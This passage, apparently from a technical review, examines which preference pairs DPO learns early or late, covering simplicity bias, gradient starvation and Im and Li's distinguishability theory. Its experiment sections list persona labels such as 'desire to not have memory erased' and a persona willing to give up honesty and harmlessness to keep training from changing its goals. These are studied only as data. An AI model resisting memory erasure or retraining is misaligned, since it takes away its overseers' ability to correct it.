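The dot product is positive when an update that lowers the loss on d also lowers the average loss on a separate validation set, and negative when it raises that average. The calculation took about ten hours on one high-end GPU for 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and a model with 1 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for substitutes that don't need gradients. One is the difference between a pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a model trained on the validation set. Another is the implicit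 reward margin. Computing both takes five minutes. In their examples, the rank correlation with influence is 0.80 for the loss difference and 0.66 for the margin.

The second correlation is surprising at first. The gradient weight σ(−margin) shrinks as the margin grows, so one would expect pairs with large margins to have little influence. But a dot product is symmetric. If a small step on d lowers the loss on the other pairs, then a small step on the other pairs also lowers the loss on d. For a learning rate η and a training loss L, one update changes the loss on a held-out pair by roughly

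change in loss(d) ≈ −η ∇L · ∇loss(d)

A held-out pair's margin is approximately the accumulated result of many such steps, so it grows quickly if the pair's gradient points the same way as those of most of the training data. On this account, models learn pairs that agree with the majority early, and learn pairs late when training on the majority doesn't increase their margin or reduces it. Zhang and colleagues did not test learning order, and the models in their experiment had trained on the pairs they scored, so the correlation is only suggestive. Still, it gives a concrete sense in which a pair's difficulty depends on the rest of the dataset.

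### Does difficulty belong to the pair or to the model?

Qi and colleagues argue that pairs that are difficult for one model are generally difficult for all. They found that three families of scoring models selected similarly useful data, with reward-model accuracies of 0.749 to 0.759, compared with 0.719 for a random selection. They infer that the rankings agree, but they don't report comparing the rankings, and two quite different subsets can be equally useful.

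Zhang and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the value of a preference pair depends on the model. When they selected data for several models, the selections overlapped to varying degrees, with more overlap within a model family than between families. This is better evidence because it compares the selections directly, but it concerns which pairs help a model, not which pairs are hard for it. Two models could have the same difficulty ranking and still benefit from different pairs, if the stronger model can learn from pairs that are too hard for the weaker one.

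The table lists what makes a pair hard under each measure. In the last column, "both" means the result depends on the pair and the model.

| Measure | A pair is hard if ... | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Learned step | its margin takes many updates to stay above 0.4, or never does | both, and the training data |
| Validation loss | its margin is low or negative under models that trained on other pairs | both, and the training data |
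| Initial error c | the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer | both |
| Implicit reward gap | its margin is low or negative under an existing model | both, but often not the model in training |
| Outside score gap | a judge gives the two answers similar scores | the pair, as that judge sees it |
| Alignment potential | the judge sees a clear difference and the model's margin is near zero | both, and the judge |
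| Length | its answers are long | the pair |
| Perplexity | the model finds its text unpredictable | both |
| Training-dynamics map | the model gives the correct label a low probability throughout training | both, and the training data |
| Alignment Data Map | its answers get similar scores, whether good or bad | the pair, as the judge sees it |
| Influence | training on it does not help with other pairs, or does harm | both, and the validation data |

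## Why do neural networks learn simple patterns first?

Gradient descent, which lowers a network's loss through many small changes to its weights, teaches the network strong and common patterns faster than weak and rare ones. Learning one pattern also leaves less loss for other patterns to reduce. Researchers call the resulting tendency to learn simple patterns first "simplicity bias", and it is the most likely reason that networks trained separately learn examples in a similar order. But researchers define "simple" in several ways, and most of their evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch.

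### What counts as simple

By one definition, a pattern is simple if it changes slowly as the input changes. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with 5 to 50 cycles across the input range. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives that, for simple networks, learning time grows with the square of the frequency, so a wave ten times as fast takes about a hundred times as long to learn. By analogy, a preference for shorter answers is a slow pattern because small edits rarely change which answer is shorter, while a preference for correct sums is a fast one because changing a single digit can change which answer is preferred.

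Another definition starts from linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's success such a classifier could explain:

explained part = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

Here Y is the correct label, F is the network's prediction and L is the linear classifier's prediction. I(F; Y) is the mutual information, or how much knowing F reduces uncertainty about Y, and I(F; Y | L) is how much F reduces that uncertainty once L is known. On one image task, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance when the two performed equally well. A random classifier with the same performance would have explained 31%.

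Other researchers define simplicity by the statistics of the data. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) used an artificial copy of a photograph dataset that kept only the average image of each class and how pairs of pixels vary together. For about 50 steps, a network trained on this copy classified real photographs as well as a network trained on the real ones. Networks trained on two more realistic copies did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) found a similar order in the pretraining of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the models best predicted text that matched only the frequencies of single tokens. Somewhat later, they best predicted text that also matched the frequencies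 of token pairs. The random seed made very little difference.

A network can learn simple patterns first by one of these definitions but not by another. The simplest network that Refinetti and colleagues studied was a single artificial neuron, which can only draw a straight boundary between two classes. Its function never became more complex, but the direction of the boundary depended at first on the class averages and later on subtler statistics. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks are biased towards patterns that occur often, and that these patterns tend to be simple. If this is true of preference training, developers could make a model learn a value earlier by adding more pairs that express it. Extra pairs would help less if the bias is towards patterns that are easy to compute.

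The results also seem to conflict on whether early patterns last. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the linear classifier still explained as much of the network's performance as before, even after the network had fitted every training example. Belrose and colleagues found that image classifiers lost much of their early ability to classify artificial images that shared a class's simple statistics, and often ended below chance. Both results can hold because a network can keep classifying the same photographs correctly while changing which patterns it uses. Similarly, a preference pair can stay above the margin threshold for the rest of a run even if the model no longer uses the pattern that first raised its margin.

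### Why strong patterns grow first

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out the exact order of learning for a linear network with one hidden layer. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the training data split into independent patterns, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. The strength s of a pattern measures how strongly the data link the two.

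For a single pattern, let a be the weight from the input to the hidden layer and b the weight from the hidden layer to the output. The network's version of the pattern then has size ab, and training reduces the squared difference between ab and s. Gradient descent changes the weights as follows, where τ is the inverse of the learning rate:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Write u for the product ab. By the product rule,

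τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u)

If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, so a² and b² both equal u:

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The growth rate is proportional to u itself. A pattern that starts near zero therefore grows very slowly, then speeds up and finally levels off at s. Integrating gives the time it takes to grow from u₀ to u:

t = (τ/2s) · ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

A pattern of strength 4 that starts at 0.01 reaches 90% of its final size after 1.02τ, while a pattern of strength 1 with the same start takes 3.40τ. If training stopped at 1.02τ, the network would have learned most of the stronger pattern, but the weaker one would have reached only 7% of its final size.

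The gap arises because the network multiplies the weights of its two layers. In a network with a single layer, the equation is τ dw/dt = s − w, and both patterns reach 90% of their final size after 2.30τ if they start from zero. The stronger pattern would still pass a fixed level like the one in the learned step before the weaker one, reaching 0.5 after 0.13τ rather than 0.69τ.

A pattern's strength, s, depends partly on how often the pattern appears, because s adds up contributions from all the training examples. In the earlier example of 20 pairs about refusing treatment and 5,000 about short answers, the network would take very roughly 250 times as long to learn the refusal pattern as the short-answer pattern, other things being equal.

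The derivation assumes squared error, while DPO uses a logistic loss, and it assumes that patterns don't interact. Saxe and colleagues also simulated a nonlinear network on the same task and got similar curves, but they warn that the similarity probably depends on the problem.

### How an early pattern can suppress a later one

In real data, several patterns often predict the same answer, and learning one can slow or stop the learning of another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, in an analysis of data where one feature appears in every example and another in only some.

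DPO's gradient weights each pair by σ(−margin), so a pair's weight falls as its margin grows. Suppose the chosen answer is kinder in all of 1,000 pairs. It is also longer in 900 of them, while the two answers in each of the other 100 have equal length. At the start, every pair has a weight of 0.5, so the weights add up to 500. Now suppose the model learns to favour long answers, and this alone raises the margin on the 900 pairs to 3. Their weights fall to 0.047 each, and the total falls to 93. This leaves less than a fifth of the original signal for learning kindness, and more than half of what remains comes from the 100 pairs with answers of equal length.

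If the kinder answer were shorter in those 100 pairs, the preference for length would lower their margins to −3 and raise their weights to 0.95 each, for a total of 138. So a few pairs that contradict the easy pattern can help a lot to keep the harder one learnable.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. If s₁ is the strength of one feature and z₂ is the trained network's response to another, the first feature starves the second when

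dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

Making the first feature stronger weakens the network's response to the second. The paper proves this for two features of unequal strength that occur in overlapping examples. The proof assumes a very wide network, whose output is approximately linear in its weights, and cross-entropy loss, which for two classes has the same logistic form as the DPO loss. In one demonstration, a network used both coordinates to separate two groups of points on a plane. After the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could narrowly separate the groups, the network used only one coordinate. Longer training, dropout and a different optimizer did not make it use both again.

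In DPO, starvation should become stronger as margins grow. At the learned-step threshold of 0.4, a pair's weight is still 0.40, only a fifth below where it started. Starvation is therefore probably mild in runs whose margins stay near that level, and much stronger in runs whose margins reach 3 or more. *Gradient Starvation* proposes a remedy that fits this reasoning, which is to penalize large outputs and so keep the gradient from shrinking.

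Simplicity bias can be extreme. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) counted a feature as simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes with it. They trained networks on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling all 249 complex features did not affect the networks' ability to separate the classes, while shuffling the simple one reduced it to chance.

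The bias persisted even when it made the networks less accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the complex ones predicted it perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed that feature, the same kind of network learned the complex ones and reached 100%. A model that fails to learn a pattern may therefore have been able to learn it, but learned an easier one instead. These datasets were artificial, though, and the easy pattern left very few errors for the networks to correct by learning the others.

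Language modelling offers many such shortcuts. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) notes that a memorized phrase, a style or a topic can each help a model predict the next token. Learning one of these lowers the loss, even if the model has not learned the deeper meaning or reasoning in the text.

Recent papers apply similar reasoning to DPO. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) divides the features of an answer into core features, which determine the preference, and spurious ones, which only correlate with it in the training data. Both contribute to the implicit reward margin, so DPO can lower its loss by using the spurious ones. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) looks at datasets where one model wrote every chosen answer and another wrote every rejected one, as in the reasoning data for Olmo 3. A model trained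 on such data can learn to tell the two writers apart instead of learning the difference in quality. The paper compared this setup with answers from a larger pool of models, keeping the prompts and the quality difference the same. The reward measurements during training differed substantially, which the paper attributes to signals other than the intended preference.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) analyses a linearized version of DPO. It shows that the logistic loss favours solutions with the largest possible minimum margin, and that the small share of pairs that remain hardest to separate determines the direction of the update. If this also holds in ordinary DPO runs, which often last only one epoch, the pairs that a simple pattern cannot separate should have the most influence late in training.

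If a model learns a pair about kindness early, that may therefore show only how quickly it learned to prefer longer answers. Testing whether it has learned anything about kindness would require pairs where the kinder answer is not the longer one.

### Early patterns take up more of a network's representation

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) give strong reasons to doubt that a deeply acquired value takes up a large part of a model's internal representations. We therefore may not be able to bypass learning order by looking inside the model. They trained small networks on strings of 32 zeros and ones to report both an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, as tests on new strings showed.

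The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The easy feature explained far more than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. A feature present in 10% of the data also explained less variation than an equally difficult one present in half of it.

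The researchers trained some networks on the hard feature first to separate the effect of difficulty from that of learning order. This narrowed the gap between the two features, but the easy one still dominated. Part of the remaining gap arises because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways, which spreads the feature over different patterns of activity. When the researchers counted all the patterns involving the hard feature's inputs, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but remained large in those that had learned both features together.

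The amount of space a value takes up in a model's representations is therefore a poor measure of how well the model applies it. A value that was learned late or appeared in few pairs could take up little space and still guide the model's answers reliably. Space is also an unreliable guide to which feature a model learned first. Lampinen and colleagues found that shape took up the most space in some image networks, even though the networks learned colour sooner. In the networks trained on zeros and ones, the hard feature ended up taking slightly more space than the easy one when training used the popular optimizer Adam and moderate dropout.

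A small representation may still be easier to disturb. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse a network's answers about the hard feature with much smaller changes to its internal activity than they needed for the easy one. Rahaman and colleagues found that random changes to a network's weights damaged fast waves more than slow ones. Both results support the idea that patterns learned late are more fragile. But when Lampinen and colleagues removed the directions in which the activity varied most, the network lost the easy feature before the hard one. None of these tests involved further training on something else, the disturbance that matters most for whether a value lasts.

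### Simple for a model that already knows a lot

A language model enters preference training with many features from pretraining, so a pattern that is complex in the abstract may be simple for that model. The equations for the two-layer network show how this can change the order of learning. Suppose pretraining has given the network a strong input weight for the pattern of strength 1, so that a starts at 2 while b starts at 0. The pattern then reaches 90% of its final size after about 0.55τ. The pattern of strength 4 still takes 1.02τ if it has to grow from 0.01. The network learns the weaker pattern first because it only has to connect an existing feature to the output.

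Experiments with language models show a similar pattern. Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that two things predicted how much a feature influenced a fine-tuned model's decisions: how easily the feature could be extracted from the model after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave for it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) built on this work and found a bias towards extractable features in reinforcement learning too. Preference distinguishability applies a similar idea to preference data by measuring how far apart a model's representations of preferred and non-preferred cases are.

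*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains the effect of pretraining in terms of description length. In this account, a learner minimizes the number of bits it takes to describe a rule plus the number of bits it takes to correct the rule's errors on N examples:

total cost = description of the rule + N × average cost of errors

Suppose a rule about length takes 100 bits to describe and another 0.5 bits per pair to correct its errors, while a rule about kindness takes 600 bits and another 0.25 bits per pair. The length rule gives the shorter total description up to 2,000 pairs, after which the kindness rule does. If pretraining has already supplied most of the information in the kindness rule, so that describing it takes only 150 more bits, the switch comes at 200 pairs.

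But pretraining doesn't necessarily change the order. Refinetti and colleagues repeated their experiment with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It learned faster and became more accurate, but it still used simple statistics before complex ones. The new task was also image classification, so this result may not apply to a language model that moves from predicting text to ranking answers.

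For a language model, a moral distinction could therefore be simpler than an arithmetic problem. Pretraining data contain many discussions of patients' rights, so a model may already have a clear internal distinction between respecting a refusal of treatment and overriding it, but no reliable way to work out when a train arrives. It could then learn the example about the father's treatment early and the one about the train late. The early learned step for the treatment example would show that pretraining had left a feature that DPO could easily use, but not how strongly DPO had made the model's answers depend on it.

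## Which preferences does training pick up fastest?

With DPO, a model learns a preference fastest when its representations already separate the preferred cases clearly from the others. It also learns faster when many training examples express the preference and when other examples push the model the same way. These factors follow from a formula Im and Li derived for a simplified form of DPO. They confirmed the effect of separation in two 7-billion-parameter models. Other researchers have since used similar calculations to predict what newer models will learn.

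### Preference distinguishability

The simplified form uses Im and Li's persona statements, to which the model answers with a single token, Yes or No. The model turns each prompt into a list of d numbers, the final hidden state, and its output layer turns that list into a score for every possible next token. Let μ₊ be the average hidden state over the statements that fit the persona, and μ₋ the average over those that contradict it. Preference distinguishability is the distance between the two averages:

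‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ = d^Δ

The exponent Δ only expresses the distance as a power of d. For Llama-2-7B, one of the two models, d is 4,096, so a distance of 8 corresponds to a Δ of 0.25 and a distance of 64 to a Δ of 0.5.

Distinguishability is a property of a group of examples, so a single preference pair doesn't have it. The definition also doesn't carry over directly to ordinary preference data, where each pair has one prompt and two different answers, because here the prompts differ and the two possible answers are always the same.

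### What the theorem bounds

Im and Li's main theorem is about DPO that trains only the output layer, W, and leaves the hidden states fixed. If the hidden states are not too scattered, then with high probability

‖W(t) − W(0)‖ ≤ 6β′ηt · d^(Δ − 1/2)

where t is the number of updates, η is the learning rate and β′ is β√d. Substituting for β′ turns the right-hand side into 6βηt‖μ₊ − μ₋‖. Doubling the distance between the two groups therefore doubles the largest possible change in the weights.

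But this is only an upper bound on how fast the output layer can change, and the layer doesn't necessarily change faster for a persona with a higher bound. A large change in the weights also doesn't mean the model has learned the right answers.

Two other results in the paper support the claim about speed more directly. The first is that, if the hidden states within each group lie close together, the boundary between Yes and No turns towards the best direction at a rate at least proportional to the distance, though only for a limited number of updates. The second is exact but covers only the first update, which moves the output layer along μ₊ − μ₋. The update's effect on the answers also depends on μ₊ − μ₋, so the average gain is proportional to the square of the distance, and a persona with twice the distinguishability gains four times as much.

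None of these results covers ordinary DPO, which also updates the other layers and so changes the hidden states during training. Experiments are needed to find out whether the prediction still holds in that case.

### Learning several preferences at once

Preference datasets mix many behaviours, and updates for one can help or harm another. For behaviour i, let bᵢ be the difference between its two average hidden states, and let b̄ be the average of these differences over all the behaviours. Im and Li show that the first DPO update is proportional to b̄ and that the average gain for behaviour i is proportional to the dot product b̄ · bᵢ. They scale this to define the behaviour's priority level:

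Pᵢ = (b̄ · bᵢ) / (‖b̄‖ ‖b*‖)

Here b* is the longest of the differences. The denominator is the same for every behaviour, so the dot product alone determines the ranking.

Suppose a model has two-dimensional hidden states and learns three invented personas. "Likes short answers" has the direction (3, 0), "respects a patient's refusal of treatment" has (0, 1), and "likes thorough answers" has (−1, 0). If each persona has the same number of statements, the average update is (0.67, 0.33).

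| Persona | Direction | Dot product | Priority level | Dot product with five times as many statements about thorough answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes short answers | (3, 0) | 2.00 | 0.89 | −0.86 |
| Respects a refusal of treatment | (0, 1) | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Likes thorough answers | (−1, 0) | −0.67 | −0.30 | 0.29 |

The model quickly learns to prefer short answers but takes longer to learn to respect refusals. It gets worse at preferring thorough answers at first, because the update that teaches it to prefer short answers pushes it in the opposite direction. The personas about refusals and thorough answers both have a distinguishability of 1, so the difference in how the model learns them comes entirely from the rest of the data.

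In the last column, the developers include five times as many statements about thorough answers, which changes the average update to (−0.29, 0.14). The model learns the preference for thorough answers fastest and gets worse on short ones, although its representations haven't changed.

Im and Li's formula gives every behaviour equal weight. If behaviour i instead makes up a share pᵢ of the data, the same derivation gives

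b̄ · bᵢ = pᵢ‖bᵢ‖² + Σ pⱼ(bⱼ · bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other behaviours. The term before the sum combines the behaviour's frequency with its distinguishability, and the sum measures how far the other examples agree with it. For thorough answers in the original mixture, these come to 0.33 and −1.

The analysis so far covers only the first update. Later, the examples about short answers lose weight in the gradient as their margins grow, while those about thorough answers gain weight. In two dimensions, this shift isn't enough to resolve the conflict. If every statement lay at its group's average, and each persona's two averages were mirror images, training would settle at a margin of about 1.4 for short answers and −0.5 for thorough ones. But a real hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and some of them probably distinguish statements about brevity from statements about thoroughness.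 The model could then learn both personas, though it would learn one of them late.

### Five personas on Llama and Mistral

Im and Li tested the theory on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which has 500 statements that fit each persona and 500 that contradict it. They trained Llama-2-7B on five personas separately. From least to most distinguishable, these were:

1. "subscribes to average utilitarianism" (the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being)
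2. "okay with building an AI with different goals to accomplish its task"
3. "optionality increasing"
4. "desire to not have memory erased"
5. "subscribes to Buddhism"

When they trained only the output layer, the loss fell faster for the more distinguishable personas. The weights also changed faster, and the change grew in proportion to the number of updates, as in the bound. They then trained all the layers for one epoch with β = 0.01, which is the most useful of the experiments because the theorem doesn't cover that case. The model again learned the more distinguishable personas faster, on both training and test statements. The pattern also held for other values of β and for Mistral-7B.

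To test priority levels, researchers trained Llama on two personas at once. "Acts like it wants to help humans but does not care about that" and "risk seeking" had a large gap in priority, and their losses separated clearly. "Desire to influence world" and "subscribes to Islam" had a small gap, and their losses fell similarly. On Mistral, the researchers paired "desire to cooperate with different AIs to achieve its goals" with each of two other personas. Its loss stayed very close to that of "has strong aesthetic preferences" for most of training, but differed more from the loss of a persona willing to give up being helpful, honest and harmless to keep training from changing its goals.

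These experiments give reasonable but narrow support for a link between separation and learning speed. They cover five personas and a few combinations, and they track the average loss for a whole persona, not the step at which the model learns each pair. More distinguishable personas may also differ in other ways that make them easier to learn.

Llama probably learns the Buddhism persona faster than the average utilitarianism persona because its statements are easier to tell apart, not because Llama is more deeply committed to Buddhism. A language model probably represents statements that endorse Buddhist teachings quite differently from statements that reject them, while statements for and against average utilitarianism may both discuss how to add up well-being. A model could have strong views about utilitarianism and still be slow to learn this persona if its hidden states did not clearly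 separate the two kinds of statement. Few people would call "willingness to make acausal trades with other AIs to help humanity" (acausal trade is cooperation between agents that can't communicate) a central moral value, yet it was one of Im and Li's examples of a highly distinguishable persona on Mistral.

### What happens as the number of values grows

In a follow-up, Im and Li (2025), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, asked how much data DPO needs when a dataset expresses many values. They again used single-token answers and trained only the output layer in the theory, but this time they followed the margin of each example. For example j it grows as

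τ drⱼ/dt = (β²/N) Σ σ(−rᵢ) Aᵢⱼ (hᵢ · hⱼ)

where the sum runs over the N training examples, rᵢ is the margin of example i, hᵢ is its final hidden state and τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The factor Aᵢⱼ compares the answers. It is 2 if both examples have the same chosen and rejected answers, −2 if these are swapped, and 0 if the examples have no answer in common. Example j can be held out of training, so in this simple setting the equation describes exactly how the margin behind the learned step grows. A held-out example gains quickly if many training examples have similar hidden states and the same correct answer.

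The theory assumes K values with equal numbers of examples, where each value has its own direction at right angles to all the others. Learning one value neither helps nor hinders learning another, so each receives only a 1/K share of every update. Early in training, the theorem bounds the margin of every training example between β²t/(8Kτ) and 5β²t/(Kτ), so doubling the number of values halves both bounds.

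That slowdown is per update. With the same number of examples for each value, a dataset covering sixteen values is sixteen times as large as a dataset covering one. At the same batch size, an epoch then has sixteen times as many updates, which should roughly make up for the slower progress on each value. Adding values mainly makes the training run longer.

Im and Li also bound the error, meaning the share of new examples whose margin is not positive. With Q examples on each side of every value,

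error ≤ 2KQ² · e^(−Q/45)

The bound falls below 5% at a Q of about 880 for ten values and about 995 for a hundred, an increase of only 13%. This illustrates Im and Li's conclusion that the number of examples per value must grow with the logarithm of the number of values. The total number of examples still grows more than elevenfold, because there are ten times as many values.

The trend is more informative than the numbers. An upper bound on the error can only show how many examples are enough, although Im and Li describe such figures as the number DPO requires. Even whether that many are enough is doubtful here, because the theorem holds only with a certain probability. In the main text's simplified version, the lower bound on that probability for ten values is negative until Q reaches at least about 160,000. The theory also assumes that the examples on each side of a value have almost identical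 hidden states.

The experiments don't depend on those constants. Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 randomly chosen personas and found that margins grew more slowly per update with more personas, on both training and test statements. This held whether they trained only the output layer or the whole model. The relationship between the number of personas and test error was close to linear for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen3-8B-Base, with R² values of 0.95 to 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit).

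The assumption that each value has the same number of pairs matters most to someone worried about a rare value. Under the formula for unequal shares, a value with few pairs gets far less than 1/K of each update, and an extra epoch doesn't change its share. For answers longer than one token, Im and Li derive a similar equation for the margin, with additional terms, but give no guarantee.

### Forecasts for newer models

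In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (2026), Sun, Conmy and Engels apply nearly the same calculation as b̄ · bᵢ to real preference data, with ordinary answers in place of Yes and No. They studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose training data are public. For the pairs in its DPO dataset, they took the difference between the model's internal activations on the chosen and rejected answers, then calculated the dot product of that difference with a direction for each value. The dot products can be computed without any training, and they predicted how the model's values would change over DPO with a rank correlation of 0.741.

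Most of that success may come from a single trait. Sun and colleagues found that the value changes were mostly due to the model refusing fewer requests, and they think their method was probably just detecting this. *Where do LLM values come from* (2026) describes the same approach applied to more models and ranks 265 values by how the models answer 43,960 queries. It reports that the directions for different values share a large component, much of which separates safe from unsafe behaviour.

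In the follow-up by Im and Li, by contrast, the hidden states for different personas were almost at right angles after the researchers subtracted what all the statements had in common. The findings may differ because one set of directions comes from short statements and the other from full answers to users, some of which are refusals. If values in ordinary answers do overlap heavily, a model can't learn them independently. A thousand pairs that reward compliance with odd but harmless requests could then change dozens of safety-related values, even though none of the pairs is about those values.

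*Where do LLM values come from* also reports two results that the simple formula can't explain. In the first, the researchers trained Olmo separately on part of its DPO data and on the same pairs with the labels swapped. Under the formula, the first updates should be equal and opposite, but the swapped labels, which favoured safer answers, changed the model's values more, perhaps because they reinforced what supervised fine-tuning had already taught it. In the second, the chosen answers in a dataset about harmlessness were safer than the rejected ones, yet the model became less safe. Even the chosen answers were much less safe than what the model would have written itself. This result is very unlikely in a Yes-or-No task, because the model has no third answer to move away from.

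*Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a closer match between forecast and outcome. Before training, Goodfire passed preference data through a model and recorded which of the model's internal concepts differed between chosen and rejected answers. The forecasts matched what the model went on to learn with an R² of 0.9. The case studies used models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and most of the studies used Dolci, the public dataset of about 260,000 pairs behind the Olmo models. Goodfire is building a product on this method. Its forecasts concern internal concepts, which may be easier to predict than the positions a model takes in its answers.

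Both lines of work measure how much a model has changed by the end of training, so they test what DPO teaches but not how soon. If stronger patterns also grow faster, as they do in the theory, the preferences a model learns most strongly should usually be the ones it learns earliest.

### Speed and importance

How often a preference appears, how easy it is to distinguish and how well it agrees with other examples don't show whether it matters morally or how firmly the model will hold it. Goodfire found that DPO on Dolci made models more likely to answer harmful requests, although the dataset's developers were trying to build good assistants. The models also learned to supply links on sensitive topics, and these links were almost always invented. They learned to write enthusiastically about a character whose flatulence kills fish. When the researchers deliberately added goblins to some training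 answers, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, including in unrelated contexts.

Developers can also make a model learn a value faster without adding pairs that express it. They could rewrite the rejected answers so that they differ more obviously from the chosen ones, or remove pairs that favor the opposite. There is some evidence that removal works. *Where do LLM values come from* reports that DPO on only the less safe half of a dataset about helpfulness made Olmo even less safe than DPO on the full dataset did.

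A late place in the learning order is just as ambiguous. A model could be slow to learn pairs about respecting a refusal of treatment because they are rare, because it barely separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones, or because thousands of other pairs reward persuading the user. Developers can check each possibility before training by counting the pairs, measuring the distance between their chosen and rejected answers in the starting model, and taking the pairs' dot product with the average of the whole dataset.

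## What do early-learned and late-learned examples contain?

In the few published examples, the two answers in the easiest pairs to learn differ mainly in style, and in the hardest pairs the preferred answer often has the opposite style. Pairs that need arithmetic or translation fall in between. Moral values hardly appear in these examples. Audits of popular preference datasets suggest this is because the two answers in most pairs barely differ in the values they express, and some values don't appear in the answers at all.

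### Nine pairs from one dataset

Gao and colleagues ranked the roughly 7,000 pairs in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k by validation loss for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They printed three pairs with the lowest losses, three near the 60th percentile and three with the highest losses.

In all three of the easiest pairs, the rejected answer imitates an excited small child. One prompt asks whether two questions about the pH of rainwater are paraphrases of each other. The chosen answer is a yes with a short explanation. The rejected answer is full of stage directions such as "giggle" and "bouncy bouncy", and it describes how to measure pH instead of answering the question. The other two prompts ask the model to put spaces between run-together words and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model could get all three pairs right by learning to avoid the childish style, even if it could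 not recognize a paraphrase.

The middle pairs look more like tests of skill. One is a request for the sum of an eight-digit and a fifteen-digit number, with no commentary. The chosen answer is correct, while the rejected one miscopies both numbers and gets the sum wrong. Another is a request for a translation from Japanese into Filipino, and the rejected answer does not convey the original meaning. The third is a question about whether cheerleaders who are cheering at a sporting event could be lying down in the locker room. Gao and colleagues consider the labels in this group correct.

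In one of the hardest pairs, the prompt asks only for punctuation in a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected answer just adds the punctuation, while the chosen answer also introduces a "detailed and long answer" and describes the coast. In another of the hardest pairs, the prompt asks whether a passage about World Cup tickets implies that you have to pay for them. The rejected answer is "Yes", while the chosen one is a breathless paragraph in a childlike voice. Gao and colleagues think both pairs are mislabeled.

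The same feature therefore appears at both ends of the ranking. The model learned to prefer plain answers to childlike ones, which made the first three pairs easy and the World Cup pair extremely hard. A pair like the World Cup one has what Im and Li call a negative priority level, because the updates that teach the majority preference lower its margin.

The hard pairs seem to include at least three kinds: pairs with wrong labels, pairs that express a minority taste, and pairs that require a skill the model lacks. The margin helps separate the last kind from the other two. A model that can't add should favour neither sum, so its margin should be near zero and its loss near 0.693. A higher loss requires a negative margin, which means the model has learned something that makes it favour the rejected response.

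| Kind of pair | Likely margin | Likely place by validation loss | Effect of swapping the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | negative | last | corrects the error |
| Minority taste | negative | last | erases the taste |
| Missing skill | near zero | middle | rewards the wrong answer |

This would explain why the arithmetic pair is at the 60th percentile and not at the end. The separation is imperfect, because a wrong label on a sum the model can't do would also leave the margin near zero. The learned step puts all three kinds at the end of the order, so it doesn't separate them.

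Margins can't distinguish wrong labels from minority tastes. Someone may really have preferred the childlike answer about the World Cup. The distinction matters much more for moral questions than for questions of style. Suppose the preferred answer urges a patient to continue treatment in 5,000 pairs and respects a patient's refusal in 20. Those 20 pairs would have high losses, just as mislabelled pairs do, so a developer who cleaned the data by removing high-loss pairs would delete them.

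None of the nine prompts contains a moral question. The nine pairs are also only about 0.1% of the dataset, and six come from the extremes of the ranking, so they can't show what a typical early or late pair contains. However, they show that a pair's rank can depend on a feature unrelated to the task in its prompt.

### Are the hardest pairs mostly labelling errors?

Gao and colleagues ran two tests of whether hard examples are simply mislabeled. In the first, they sorted the Argilla pairs from easy to hard, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the hardest 40%, and trained the Mistral model on the pairs in that order. In earlier runs, the model's performance had declined once training reached the hard pairs. It still declined with the labels swapped, so they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause.

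The test can rule out only a very high error rate, because swapping every label in a block reduces the number of errors only if more than half the labels were wrong to begin with. The hardest 40% of the dataset is about 2,800 pairs. If 30% of those had wrong labels, the swap would correct 840 and make the other 1,960 wrong. This block starts at about the 60th percentile, where the three printed pairs have correct labels, so the swap must have trained the model to prefer some wrong sums and bad translations.

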